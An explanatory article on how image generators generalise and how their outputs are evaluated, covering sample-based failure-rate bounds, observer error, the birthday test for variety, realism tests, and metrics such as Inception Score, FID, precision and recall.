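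Kamb and Ganguli's formulas, which need no training, closely predicted the individual outputs of trained networks. On four datasets of small images, the median r², a measure of agreement where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best model on each. The theory also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture can each turn into a leg, and nothing limits the total number of legs. Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. For one such model, the median r² fell to 0.77, so the mosaic account only partly explains these models.

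### Memorisation

If perfect training leads to copying, a diffusion model can generalise only by not fully meeting its training objective. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) contrasts this with a classifier, which can memorise its training examples and still label new pictures correctly. Researchers have proposed that limited network size, the training process or the architecture prevents copying, but it is unclear how these factors interact. Marion and Wu recommend studying what a model learns before it starts to memorise.

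*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) calls it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise. That seems too cautious if generalising means producing new faces, which the models of Kadkhodaie and colleagues did, but it is fair if generalising means learning the true distribution of faces, because nobody has that distribution to compare the models' output with.

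The usual safeguard is to stop training when the model's error on unseen images is lowest. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, found that this can be too late, because the outputs start moving unusually close to individual training images while the error on unseen images is still falling. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art models reconstruct training images better than unseen ones, and that this gap grows during training whether or not any output is a copy. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) describes memorisation and generalisation as largely unexplored in models that generate from a condition such as a caption.

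### Verdicts from outside the dataset

A copying model, a mosaic-making model and a model of the intended concept can all agree with the dataset, so agreement with it can't identify the concept. Either the network's bias happens to select the right concept, or someone has to supply judgements about pictures outside the dataset. If the learner in Gold's game also sees labelled non-members, identification becomes possible for every countable list, and Kalavasis and colleagues showed that generation with exact breadth also becomes possible.

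In the 2 by 2 example, a designer who considers all 8,192 concepts needs 13 more verdicts, one for each remaining image. A designer with a shortlist needs far fewer. Suppose the dataset contains only photographs of men, and the plausible concepts are "face", "male face", "adult face" and "man's face". More photographs of men can't distinguish these concepts, because they belong to all four. Two verdicts are enough, one on a picture of a woman and one on a picture of a boy. If both pictures belong, the concept is "face". If only the woman belongs, it is "adult face", if only the boy belongs, it is "male face", and if neither belongs, it is "man's face".

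## What an observer can verify by looking at outputs

A few verdicts can settle whether a designer means "face" or "male face", but they don't show whether a generator has learned that concept. An observer can investigate that by looking at its outputs. Validity concerns the pictures the generator produces, so a sample of them is direct evidence. Coverage also concerns pictures that haven't come up yet, so it needs other tests.

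### Validity from a clean sample

Suppose a horse generator produces something other than a horse picture with probability p, and the observer judges every output correctly. Then n independent outputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, the chance that 300 outputs all pass is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A generator that fails 1 per cent of the time or more is therefore unlikely to produce 300 passes in a row.

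For a general bound, we can look for the failure rate at which a clean sample has a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all n outputs pass, the observer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no failures less than about 5 per cent of the time. For 300 outputs, this bound is 1 per cent. If one of the 300 fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

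A sample with no failures can't prove strict validity, however large it is. It only puts an upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound shrinks slowly as the sample grows. To show that fewer than one output in a million fails, an observer has to check 3 million outputs and find no failures, which takes 35 days without a break at one picture per second. At that failure rate, the 4 billion images that people create each week with OpenAI's products would still include up to 4,000 failures.

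The calculation also assumes that the 300 outputs are a random sample of what the generator will produce in use, which rules out pictures that a developer picked for a publication. The generator has to stay the same, so the count starts again after further training or a change of settings. The requests have to stay the same too, because 300 good pictures for the prompt "a horse" give no bound on the failure rate for "a horse jumping over a car". Finally, the calculation does not hold if the developer keeps trying until the result is good. If 20 versions of a generator each fail 1 per cent of the time, about one of them will produce a clean sample of 300 by luck.

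### Correcting for the observer's mistakes

Real observers reject some valid outputs and accept some failures. Let α be the share of valid outputs that the observer wrongly rejects, and β the share of failures that the observer wrongly accepts. The overall rejection rate r then has two parts:

$$r = (1-p)\,\alpha + p\,(1-\beta) = \alpha + p\,(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

If the observer rejects 5 per cent of the outputs, α is 2 per cent and β is 30 per cent, the true failure rate is

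$$p = \frac{r-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta} = \frac{0.05-0.02}{1-0.02-0.30} \approx 4.4\%$$

Out of 1,000 outputs, about 44 are failures, and the observer catches 31 of them. The observer also rejects 19 of the 956 valid outputs, for a total of 50 rejections. The 13 missed failures and 19 wrongly rejected outputs nearly cancel, but only by coincidence. If α, the share of valid outputs that the observer rejects, were 4 per cent instead of 2, the same rejection rate would imply a failure rate of only 1.5 per cent. With a sample of 1,000, the estimated failure rate of 4.4 per cent also has a sampling margin of about 2 percentage points either way.

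When most outputs are valid, a small error in α matters a great deal. People who saw photographs for 20 milliseconds answered wrongly about 6 per cent of the time, and observers with the same error rate on valid outputs would reject about 6 per cent of a perfect generator's work. A researcher can estimate α and β by adding pictures already known to be valid or invalid to the sample. If observers make mistakes independently, a majority vote among three of them reduces the β of 30 per cent to about 22 per cent and the α of 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

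Voting does not correct mistakes that all observers share, and those may be the mistakes that matter most. Suppose a generator is meant to produce X-rays showing malignant tumours, but 2 per cent of its outputs have smeared ribs and another 10 per cent show a harmless shadow instead of a tumour. If observers without medical training catch every smeared rib but accept every harmless shadow, they will reject 2 per cent of the outputs when 12 per cent are failures. Checking more outputs or adding similar observers would make the estimated failure rate more precise but would not correct it.

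The formula would still give 12 per cent if the researcher knew that β was 10/12, or 83 per cent. But if the researcher measured β using only smeared X-rays, they would get zero. The known failures used to measure β have to include each kind of failure about as often as the generator produces it, and someone has to identify those failures another way, such as by biopsy.

### Why the observer has to supply failures

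Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, for most lists of candidate concepts, no program can replace the observer by studying a large supply of examples, such as horse pictures, and then working out whether the generator's outputs belong with them. They were writing about language models, whose false statements are known as hallucinations, but the mathematics applies to any generator.

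One extension of Gold's game adds a generator, whose possible outputs form a set G. A detector sees examples from the opponent's language, K, one at a time, and can ask whether any particular item is in G. After each example, it guesses whether every item in G is also in K. It succeeds if its guesses are right from some point on.

The opponent's strategy with the integer languages defeats every detector as well as every learner. Suppose the generator can output any integer. Each time the opponent counts upwards from a new lowest number, the detector must eventually answer "invalid", because K might contain nothing lower. The opponent then starts again from the next lower number. If this continues forever, K is the set of all integers and the generator is valid, but the detector has answered "invalid" infinitely often.

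Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is possible for a list of candidate languages exactly when a learner can identify the true language, K, in the limit. A learner that has identified K can check the outputs against it. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can run it on each candidate as if that candidate were the generator's set of outputs. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks part of K, and the detector eventually rules out every candidate that contains anything outside K, so the first remaining candidate on the list is K.

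Detection becomes possible if the opponent goes through every item in the space and labels it as a member or a non-member. The detector can then answer "valid" until it finds a labelled non-member that the generator can output, and "invalid" from then on. A valid generator has no such item, while an invalid one has at least one, and its label must eventually appear. This works for every countable list.

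The theorem gives the observer a formal role. A dataset of horse photographs shows only horses, so a person who rejects a picture adds a negative label, which the dataset lacks. Inspecting the generator's outputs is also much faster than waiting for an opponent to reach a relevant item. If 1 per cent of outputs fail, an observer finds the first failure after checking 100 outputs on average.

However, the theorem assumes that every label is correct. An observer who mislabels 2 per cent of valid outputs as invalid would reject a perfect generator after about 50 pictures, and the observers who accept harmless shadows might never reject the X-ray generator for them. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection still works with noisy labels and how many labelled failures it needs. Until someone answers these questions, the correction with α and β is more useful for real observers.

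### Coverage and the birthday test

Checking pictures one at a time can't reveal poor coverage, since a generator that repeats one perfect face would pass. Anyone who saw the pictures side by side would notice the repetition, but they might miss it if the generator could produce 100,000 different faces. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) proposed a test based on the birthday paradox.

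Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. If a generator produces N images with equal probability, s samples contain no duplicate with a probability of about

$$e^{-s^2/2N}$$

This equals one half when s is about 1.18 times the square root of N, so a batch of about 1,180 samples from a million images has an even chance of containing a duplicate. The batch contains nearly 700,000 pairs, too many for a person to compare, so a program selects the 20 most similar pairs and a person decides whether any of them are duplicates. Arora and Zhang repeated this with new batches to find roughly how large a batch had to be to contain a duplicate at least half the time. They squared that size to get a rough estimate of N.

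| Generator | Training images | Batch size | Rough estimate of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | CelebA faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI | CelebA faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN | CIFAR-10 horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN | CIFAR-10 cars | 50 | 2,500 |

DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, produced less variety than the more than 200,000 photographs in its training set, CelebA. The generated cars were also less varied than the 6,000 car pictures in CIFAR-10. Yet the duplicates did not closely resemble any training photograph, so these GANs had not simply memorised their data. DCGAN's variety grew almost in proportion to the size of its discriminator before levelling off. This fits an earlier theoretical result that a small set of images can fool a discriminator of limited size.

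ALI adds a network that turns images back into lists of numbers, which some researchers had hoped would prevent mode collapse. ALI did better in the test, but Arora, Risteski and Zhang proved in *Do GANs learn the distribution?* that its training objective cannot rule out serious mode collapse.

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the estimate assumes all images are about equally likely. If a generator produced one image 10 per cent of the time and otherwise never repeated itself, 20 samples would probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness would itself be a fault. That is reasonable, but an observer who finds a duplicate still cannot tell whether the generator has low variety or overproduces a few images.

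A batch without duplicates is easier to interpret, because duplicates are rarest when all images are equally likely. If a generator can produce at most s²/6 different images, a batch of s samples will contain a duplicate at least 95 per cent of the time. So if 1,200 samples contain no duplicates, the generator can probably produce more than 240,000 different images, as long as the program and the observer didn't miss a duplicate.

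People also have to decide what counts as a duplicate. A GAN's outputs almost never match in every pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. This worked for sharp pictures of faces but not for the blurry ones that variational autoencoders produce. With a GAN trained on bedrooms, the program mostly selected pairs of corrupted pictures with the same noise pattern, which made up 43 of 900 outputs. *Estimating the Support Size of GANs for High Energy Physics* applied the test to simulated readings from a particle detector and found that the definition of a duplicate was the method's greatest limitation.

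Even a perfect count would measure variety, not coverage of the intended concept. A generator could produce a billion different faces and no women.

### How much of the range a sample can reveal

A distribution's *support size* is the number of different items it can produce. No finite sample can put an upper limit on this number, because a generator might be able to produce a huge number of images that it almost never does. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020) therefore calls the general problem ill-posed and assumes a minimum probability for every item. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. According to *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (2024), the statistician I. J. Good thought they could usually estimate "only an approximate lower bound".

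Anne Chao's estimator gives such a bound. If φ₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample and φ₂ the number that appear exactly twice, the estimated minimum number of unseen kinds is

$$\frac{\varphi_1^2}{2\,\varphi_2}$$

Suppose an observer sorts a sample of horse pictures by breed and finds 40 breeds, of which 10 appear once and 5 appear twice. The estimated number of unseen breeds is 10²/(2 × 5) = 10, so the generator can probably produce at least 50. When many breeds appear only once, the sample has probably missed others.

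Counting individual images this way is much less practical. For a fixed tolerance, the algorithm in *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* needs samples proportional to n/log n to test whether a distribution has at most n items. Ignoring constants, dividing by the logarithm reduces the sample count by a factor of only about 14 for a million images, and the reduction makes no practical difference for the more than 10^3,699 pictures of a horse.

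An observer can instead check whether the generator covers a particular kind of picture, such as pictures of foals. One foal among the outputs proves that the generator can produce a foal. If none of 300 outputs shows a foal, the same calculation as for failures implies that foals probably make up less than 1 per cent of the generator's output, though it may still be able to produce them.

### Asking for a particular picture

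A researcher can look for pictures that a generator cannot produce by taking a real photograph and searching for an input that makes the generator reproduce it. The photograph should not come from the training data, which the model may have memorised. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to GANs trained on photographs of churches and bedrooms.

A segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, measured how much of the picture area each class covered in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images of churches. People, cars and fences covered less area in the generated images than in the real ones. The generator had mostly left them out instead of drawing them badly, so an observer looking at one image at a time would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

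Bau and colleagues then tried to reproduce real photographs that contained the missing objects. Searching for the right list of input numbers did not work on a GAN with 15 layers, because the search got stuck on poor solutions. A failed search would then have shown nothing about the generator. So they cut the generator into two parts:

$$G(z) = G_f\big(g(z)\big)$$

Here g is the first few layers of G, and G_f is the rest. The search is for the internal values r that make G_f(r) as close as possible to the photograph. G_f can produce any image that G can, so if G_f cannot reproduce the photograph, neither can G.

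On 100 images that the GAN had generated, this search recovered the originals almost perfectly. On real photographs, large human figures and fences were missing from the reconstructions, and the bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. This is strong evidence that the generators could not generate these things, although the search might have been less reliable on images that the GAN could produce but rarely did.

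A good reconstruction is weaker evidence, because G_f may need internal values that the first layers never produce. Showing that the whole generator can produce the photograph requires finding an input z that produces it. In either case, almost no reconstruction matches every pixel, so a person still has to decide whether a difference matters.

The segmentation network could find only objects in its 336 classes. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed list of names with 32,000 visual features that a network learned to break images down into. They used these features to compare real photographs with pictures that four diffusion models generated from the same captions. The models underproduced bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and overproduced palm trees and wooden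 backgrounds. An observer would be unlikely to think of checking for the white space. The method can still miss any kind of picture that the 32,000 features do not capture.

### What happens inside the generator

Even a complete check of a network's outputs would not show how it produces them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with two small networks that each draw one picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the finished picture records its response to every possible input. Users of the website Picbreeder had bred one network by repeatedly choosing among variations. Kumar and colleagues trained the other to reproduce its picture, and the two skulls look identical.

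Changing certain single weights in the bred network altered a recognisable feature, such as the height of the mouth, and usually kept the skull symmetrical. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture meaninglessly. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, later trained networks to draw a butterfly, and made their internal patterns more orderly by penalising those that another network could not easily compress. The picture was nearly the same with and without the penalty. Kumar and colleagues suspect that disorderly internal patterns make large models worse at generalising, but drawing one skull is far too simple a task to establish that.

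Researchers can study how an image generator works by changing its internal values and watching the outputs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did this in *GAN Dissection* with GANs trained on images of rooms and churches. They compared where each internal unit was active with where a segmentation network found objects such as trees. Because a match could be a coincidence, they also set units to zero and looked at how the images changed.

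In a GAN that generated conference rooms, switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people. Switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser, perhaps because the GAN had learned that a conference room always has them. In a GAN that generated churches, switching on the units for doors added doors to buildings, in a style that suited each building, but did not add them to trees or the sky. This experiment is better evidence that the GAN had learned where doors belong than ordinary outputs would be, because a GAN that had merely copied such scenes could also produce images with doors only on buildings.

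Interpreting the units still required people. For 201 of 512 units in a generator of living room images, at least half of the people who described the unit agreed on a word for it. The segmentation network gave no confident label to a unit that responded to white bars at the top and bottom of a picture, because none of its labels described them.

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) later found that recognising a concept inside a diffusion model is easier than controlling it. They studied internal features that reliably indicated whether and where a picture would contain an object such as a horse. Turning the horse features down slightly often left the horse in place, while turning them down strongly caused severe distortions. Using the features only to locate the horse, and replacing the internal values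 there with values from elsewhere in the same picture, worked better. They still had to check the model's outputs to test these internal changes, using an image classifier to judge whether the object had gone and a vision-language model to look for distortions.

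## How GAN evaluations approximate the human check

A failure rate is easy to estimate if someone answers "is this a picture of a horse?" for a random sample of outputs. Published evaluations of image generators rarely use this check. In some, people judge whether a picture is a real photograph or a generated one, which is called a *realism test*. Most use a formula instead of a person.

A picture can pass one of these tests and fail the other:

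| Picture | Does it show a horse? | Would people take it for a photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon horse | Yes | No |
| Flawless generated zebra | No | Yes |
| Photorealistic horse with five legs | Observers may disagree | Perhaps, at a glance |

A horse generator that produced only cartoons would fail a realism test, even if its designers count cartoons as horse pictures. A generator that produced only perfectly realistic pictures of zebras would pass, unless the judges knew it was supposed to produce horses.

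People can usually judge whether a picture fits a concept faster than whether it is real. Telling a good generated face from a photograph, for example, takes much longer than spotting a dog. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (Krishna, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which workers watched a stream of pictures, each shown for 100 milliseconds, and pressed a key whenever they saw a dog. The workers missed some dogs and pressed the key several pictures late, so a program estimated which pictures they had meant. When it combined five workers' answers, 97 per cent of the pictures it labelled as dogs did show dogs.

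### Realism tests

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) reports an early realism test on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers correctly classified 78.7 per cent of the images in a mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and GAN outputs. The results changed drastically when the researchers told workers about their mistakes, because the workers learned which flaws to look for. A realism score therefore depends on the observers' training as well as on the generator.

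Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, tried to standardise these tests. They hired only people who had correctly classified at least 65 per cent of both the real and the generated pictures in a trial of 100, and used 30 of them for each generator. HYPE has two versions:

- The timed version flashes one picture at a time, starting at 500 milliseconds, and then shows noise to wipe out any afterimage. If the person keeps answering correctly, the exposures get shorter, down to 100 milliseconds. After mistakes they get longer, up to 1,000. This "adaptive staircase" should settle at the exposure where the person is right about 75 per cent of the time.
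- The untimed version shows 50 real and 50 generated pictures. The score is the percentage of all 100 that the person gets wrong, so 50 per cent is what guessing would produce.

The untimed version took ten minutes per person instead of an hour, cost about $60 per generator instead of $360, and ranked the face generators in the same order. These are the results for four GANs trained on CelebA faces at 64 by 64 pixels:

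| Generator | Timed score | Untimed score | Generated faces taken for real | Real faces taken for generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated | 439 ms | 50.7% | 62.2% | 39.3% |
| ProGAN | 364 ms | 40.3% | 46.2% | 34.4% |
| BEGAN | about 100 ms | 10.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| WGAN-GP | about 100 ms | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.9% |

"Truncated" means the researchers drew StyleGAN's random inputs from near the average, which gives cleaner but more similar pictures. People judged 62.2 per cent of these faces and 60.7 per cent of actual photographs to be real, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

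WGAN-GP's faces fooled people only 1.7 per cent of the time, but people may have recognised a face in most of the others and rejected it for smeared hair or odd colours. A low realism score is therefore weak evidence of low validity. A high score is better evidence of high validity, at least when the judges know what the training photographs look like, but it also depends on the size of the picture. On FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, truncated StyleGAN scored only 27.6 per cent. FFHQ differs from CelebA in more than picture size, but small pictures presumably hide many flaws.

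HYPE wasn't designed to measure coverage. Zhou and colleagues say people may notice similarities between the pictures they see, and suggest adding an automatic measure of diversity.

### Faces that look more real than real ones

By 2022, face generators had passed this kind of test with full-size images. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed 315 people a mixture of photographs and faces from StyleGAN2, StyleGAN's successor. People correctly identified faces as real or generated 48.2 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group, which learned what flaws to look for and received feedback after each answer, reached 59 per cent. A third group rated the generated faces as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones.

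Elizabeth Miller and colleagues reported in 2023 that people judged 66 per cent of generated white faces to be human, but only 51 per cent of photographs of white people. The participants who made the most mistakes tended to be the most confident. The generated faces were also more average and less memorable than the real ones, which may partly explain why they seemed real.

If people reject unusual faces as fake, a realism test favours generators that leave them out. A study of a wider range of pictures suggests that this isn't a general problem. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) had an average of 13 people judge each real photograph, and found that people did not mistake rare images for fake ones. However, their measure of rarity came from a neural network and may not match what makes a face look unusual to a person.

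Later studies have not found that people are catching up. In 2025, Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz with many kinds of picture. The players were right 62 per cent of the time, and did better on portraits than on landscapes. Also in 2025, Katie Gray and colleagues found that people with ordinary face-recognition skills identified only 31 per cent of generated faces as generated. Five minutes of training on typical flaws raised this to 51 per cent.

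Asking people "is this real?" is becoming uninformative for photorealistic generators, because the answers are close to guesses whether or not the generator still has faults. "Is this a face?" remains easy to answer, but nearly every output would pass. The remaining faults are more likely to concern coverage, or details that people notice only when asked about them, such as the number of legs.

### The Inception Score

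Human tests are too slow to repeat throughout training, so Salimans and colleagues also proposed an automatic substitute. It uses Inception, a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. For a picture x, Inception returns a probability p(y|x) for each class y. Averaging these probabilities over all of a generator's outputs gives p(y). The *Inception Score* is

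$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score replaces two of the observer's judgements, that each picture shows something recognisable and that the pictures differ from one another.

Suppose the only classes are "horse" and "zebra". If the network labels half of the outputs "horse" and half "zebra", each with probability 1, the score is 2, the maximum for two classes. If each label instead has probability 0.9, the score falls to about 1.45. If the network labels every output "horse" with probability 1, p(y|x) equals p(y) for every picture, and the score is 1, the minimum. A perfect horse generator could therefore get the worst possible score if the network gave all its horses the same label.

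The formula also never uses a real photograph. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* notes that a model which memorises one picture per ImageNet class gets a high score. With 1,000 classes the maximum is 1,000, and such a model could approach it if the network were nearly certain of each picture. Real ImageNet photographs scored only about 64 in *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018), because the network is less certain about them.

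Barratt and Sharma also found that retraining the network can change the score for the same pictures. Two versions with almost the same accuracy gave the CIFAR-10 photographs scores of 9.7 and 10.9, a difference large enough to account for some published claims of progress.

The 1,000 classes may not suit the concept either. Inception's most frequent labels for CIFAR-10 photographs included "milk can", "fox squirrel" and "sorrel". In ImageNet, "sorrel" means a reddish-brown horse, so that label was probably right, although Barratt and Sharma list it as a strange answer and explain it as a garden herb. "Milk can" is harder to justify, since CIFAR-10 has no such class.

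### Fréchet Inception Distance

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which became the standard way to compare image generators. FID compares generated images with real photographs. It replaces an observer who looks at a large collection of each and judges how similar the collections are.

To compute FID, a program runs both collections, usually 50,000 pictures each, through Inception. It keeps 2,048 numbers per picture from the layer just before the network chooses a class. It then calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these numbers for the real (r) and generated (g) pictures:

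$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. With only one number per picture, the formula becomes

$$\text{FID} = (\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation. A lower FID is better.

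Suppose the one number is the brightness of the horse's coat, and real photographs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Three generators might then do as follows:

- The first produces horses with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so its FID is 1 + 1 = 2.
- The second produces one perfect horse of brightness 10 over and over, so its FID is 0 + 4 = 4.
- The third gives every horse a fifth leg but has the right mean and standard deviation, so its FID is 0.

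The third result would be less likely with 2,048 numbers, since some of them may depend on the legs. Heusel and colleagues tested this sort of sensitivity by damaging pictures. FID rose steadily as they added more noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls. It also rose as they mixed more ImageNet pictures into a set of CelebA faces, so FID responds when a collection contains items from outside the concept.

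A low FID still doesn't guarantee that the collections are alike, because the formula uses only means and covariances. Suppose half of the real horses have a brightness of 8 and half have 12, so the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2. A generator that gives three quarters of its horses a brightness of 10, one eighth 6 and one eighth 14 has the same mean and standard deviation. Its FID is therefore zero, even though none of its horses has the same brightness as a real one.

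In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from noise and adjusted the pixels of 512 images until their mean and covariance nearly matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, yet their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs. (Both values are high because small samples inflate FID.) No ordinary generator would produce these images by accident, but any observer would reject them all. Chen proposes a measure based on how similar individual pictures are to one another. On this measure, where higher means further from the reference set, the noise scored 17.2 and the real photographs 0.86.

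A more practical problem is that Inception's numbers mostly reflect ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include seat belts and bow ties but no faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found that the parts of a generated face picture that affect FID most are, on average, outside the face.

They then lowered FID without changing the generator. They counted how many real face photographs Inception put in each class, such as "seat belt", and kept generated pictures only until each class had the same count. The FID of a StyleGAN2 face generator fell from 5.30 to 4.70. When they replaced Inception with CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, the distance fell only from 2.76 to 2.74.

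This can also happen unintentionally. Some GANs use a discriminator pretrained on ImageNet, so the generator learns to match the features that FID measures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that one such model, a version of FastGAN, had an FID similar to StyleGAN2's, although people rated its pictures as worse.

### Precision and recall

FID combines the quality and the variety of the pictures in a single number. To separate them, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, built a measure from what they call "binary membership queries", which sounds much closer to the observer's task. It works as follows:

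1. A network turns every picture into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space.
2. The program draws a sphere around each real picture, just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour. Together the spheres approximate the region of real pictures.
3. *Precision* is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one of these spheres.
4. The program then draws spheres around the generated pictures in the same way. *Recall* is the share of real pictures that fall inside at least one of those.

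Precision approximates validity, and recall approximates coverage. In a test of four versions of StyleGAN, these two metrics showed differences that FID did not. One version produced good faces with limited variety, and another produced varied faces that were nearly all broken. Their FIDs were almost the same, but the second had much lower precision.

The spheres surround the real pictures in the dataset, though, so they test whether a generated picture is close to one of those, not whether it fits the concept. If the real pictures are all of wild horses, a perfect picture of a saddled horse may fall outside every sphere and count as a failure. A picture of a five-legged horse may pass because its coat, grass and sky resemble those in a real picture.

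Isolated real pictures also cause errors. Suppose each picture is a single number, the real ones are 1, 2, 3 and 9, and each real picture's sphere extends to its nearest neighbour. The sphere around 9 then has a radius of 6 and covers everything from 3 to 15. A generated picture at 14 therefore counts as realistic, although it is far from every real picture.

*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) uses large spheres to construct a counterexample. The generated sample contains only copies of 1 and 9, the two real pictures that are furthest apart. Precision is 1 because both are real. Recall is also 1 because the spheres around them have radius 8 and cover all four real pictures. The counterexample works only if the sample contains one copy of each. In the usual sample of 50,000, the repeated copies would be one another's nearest neighbours, so the spheres would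 have radius zero and recall would fall sharply.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes two replacements that are less sensitive to isolated pictures. "Density" counts how many real pictures' spheres contain each generated picture. The generated picture at 14 is inside only one sphere, so it counts half as much as one at 2.5, which is inside two. Precision counts them equally. "Coverage", in that paper's narrower sense, is the share of real pictures whose spheres contain at least one generated picture. This avoids drawing spheres around the generated pictures, which may include outliers.

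### Comparing the measures with people

HYPE's human scores for CelebA faces conflict sharply with FID, where lower is better. Truncated StyleGAN had the best human score, 50.7 per cent, but the worst FID, 131.7. ProGAN had a human score of 40.3 per cent and an FID of 2.5. WGAN-GP, whose faces almost never fooled anyone, also had a better FID than truncated StyleGAN, at 43.6. Across the six face generators that Zhou and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between human scores and FID was −0.03, where −1 would be perfect agreement, though six generators are too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

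Part of this disagreement is legitimate, because people judged one picture at a time, while FID also rises when variety is missing. On FFHQ, truncation, which reduces variety, raised StyleGAN's human score from 19.0 to 27.6 per cent but worsened its FID from 4.4 to 13.8. That increase in FID is far too small to explain the 131.7 on CelebA, so something else probably contributed.

Stein and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale. They generated 100,000 pictures with each of 41 models, trained on four datasets, and collected 207,000 answers from more than 1,000 paid participants. Each participant saw one picture at a time and decided whether it was real. The researchers then compared people's error rates with 17 automatic measures.

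On three of the four datasets, diffusion models fooled people significantly more often than GANs did, yet GANs often had the better FID. Outside CIFAR-10, no common Inception-based measure correlated strongly with the human results. Stein and colleagues measured the diversity of images within each ImageNet class and found that it did not explain this mismatch. A GAN called GigaGAN was further from the training data's diversity than most of the diffusion models were, but still had a better FID.

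The main problem was the network rather than the distance formula. When the researchers computed the same distance using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large, varied collection of photographs, the results agreed much better with human judgement. The precision metric did not reliably match human judgement even with these better features.

Good scores on these measures don't rule out copying. A generator that reproduced its training photographs would fool people and have an excellent FID. Stein and colleagues tested measures meant to detect memorisation. Two of these measures gave nearly the same results when the researchers replaced the training photographs with ones the models had never seen. The researchers recommend searching for copied pictures directly, though this is laborious.

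Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, replaced both the network and the formula. Their measure, CMMD, uses CLIP's vectors and averages the similarity of pairs of pictures:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(x,x')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(y,y')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(x,y)\big], \qquad k(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here x and x′ are two random real pictures, y and y′ are two random generated ones, and k is close to 1 for similar pictures and close to 0 for very different ones. The result is zero only if the two distributions are equal. In the example with coats of brightness 8 and 12, where FID was zero, this formula gives about 0.86 if σ is 1.

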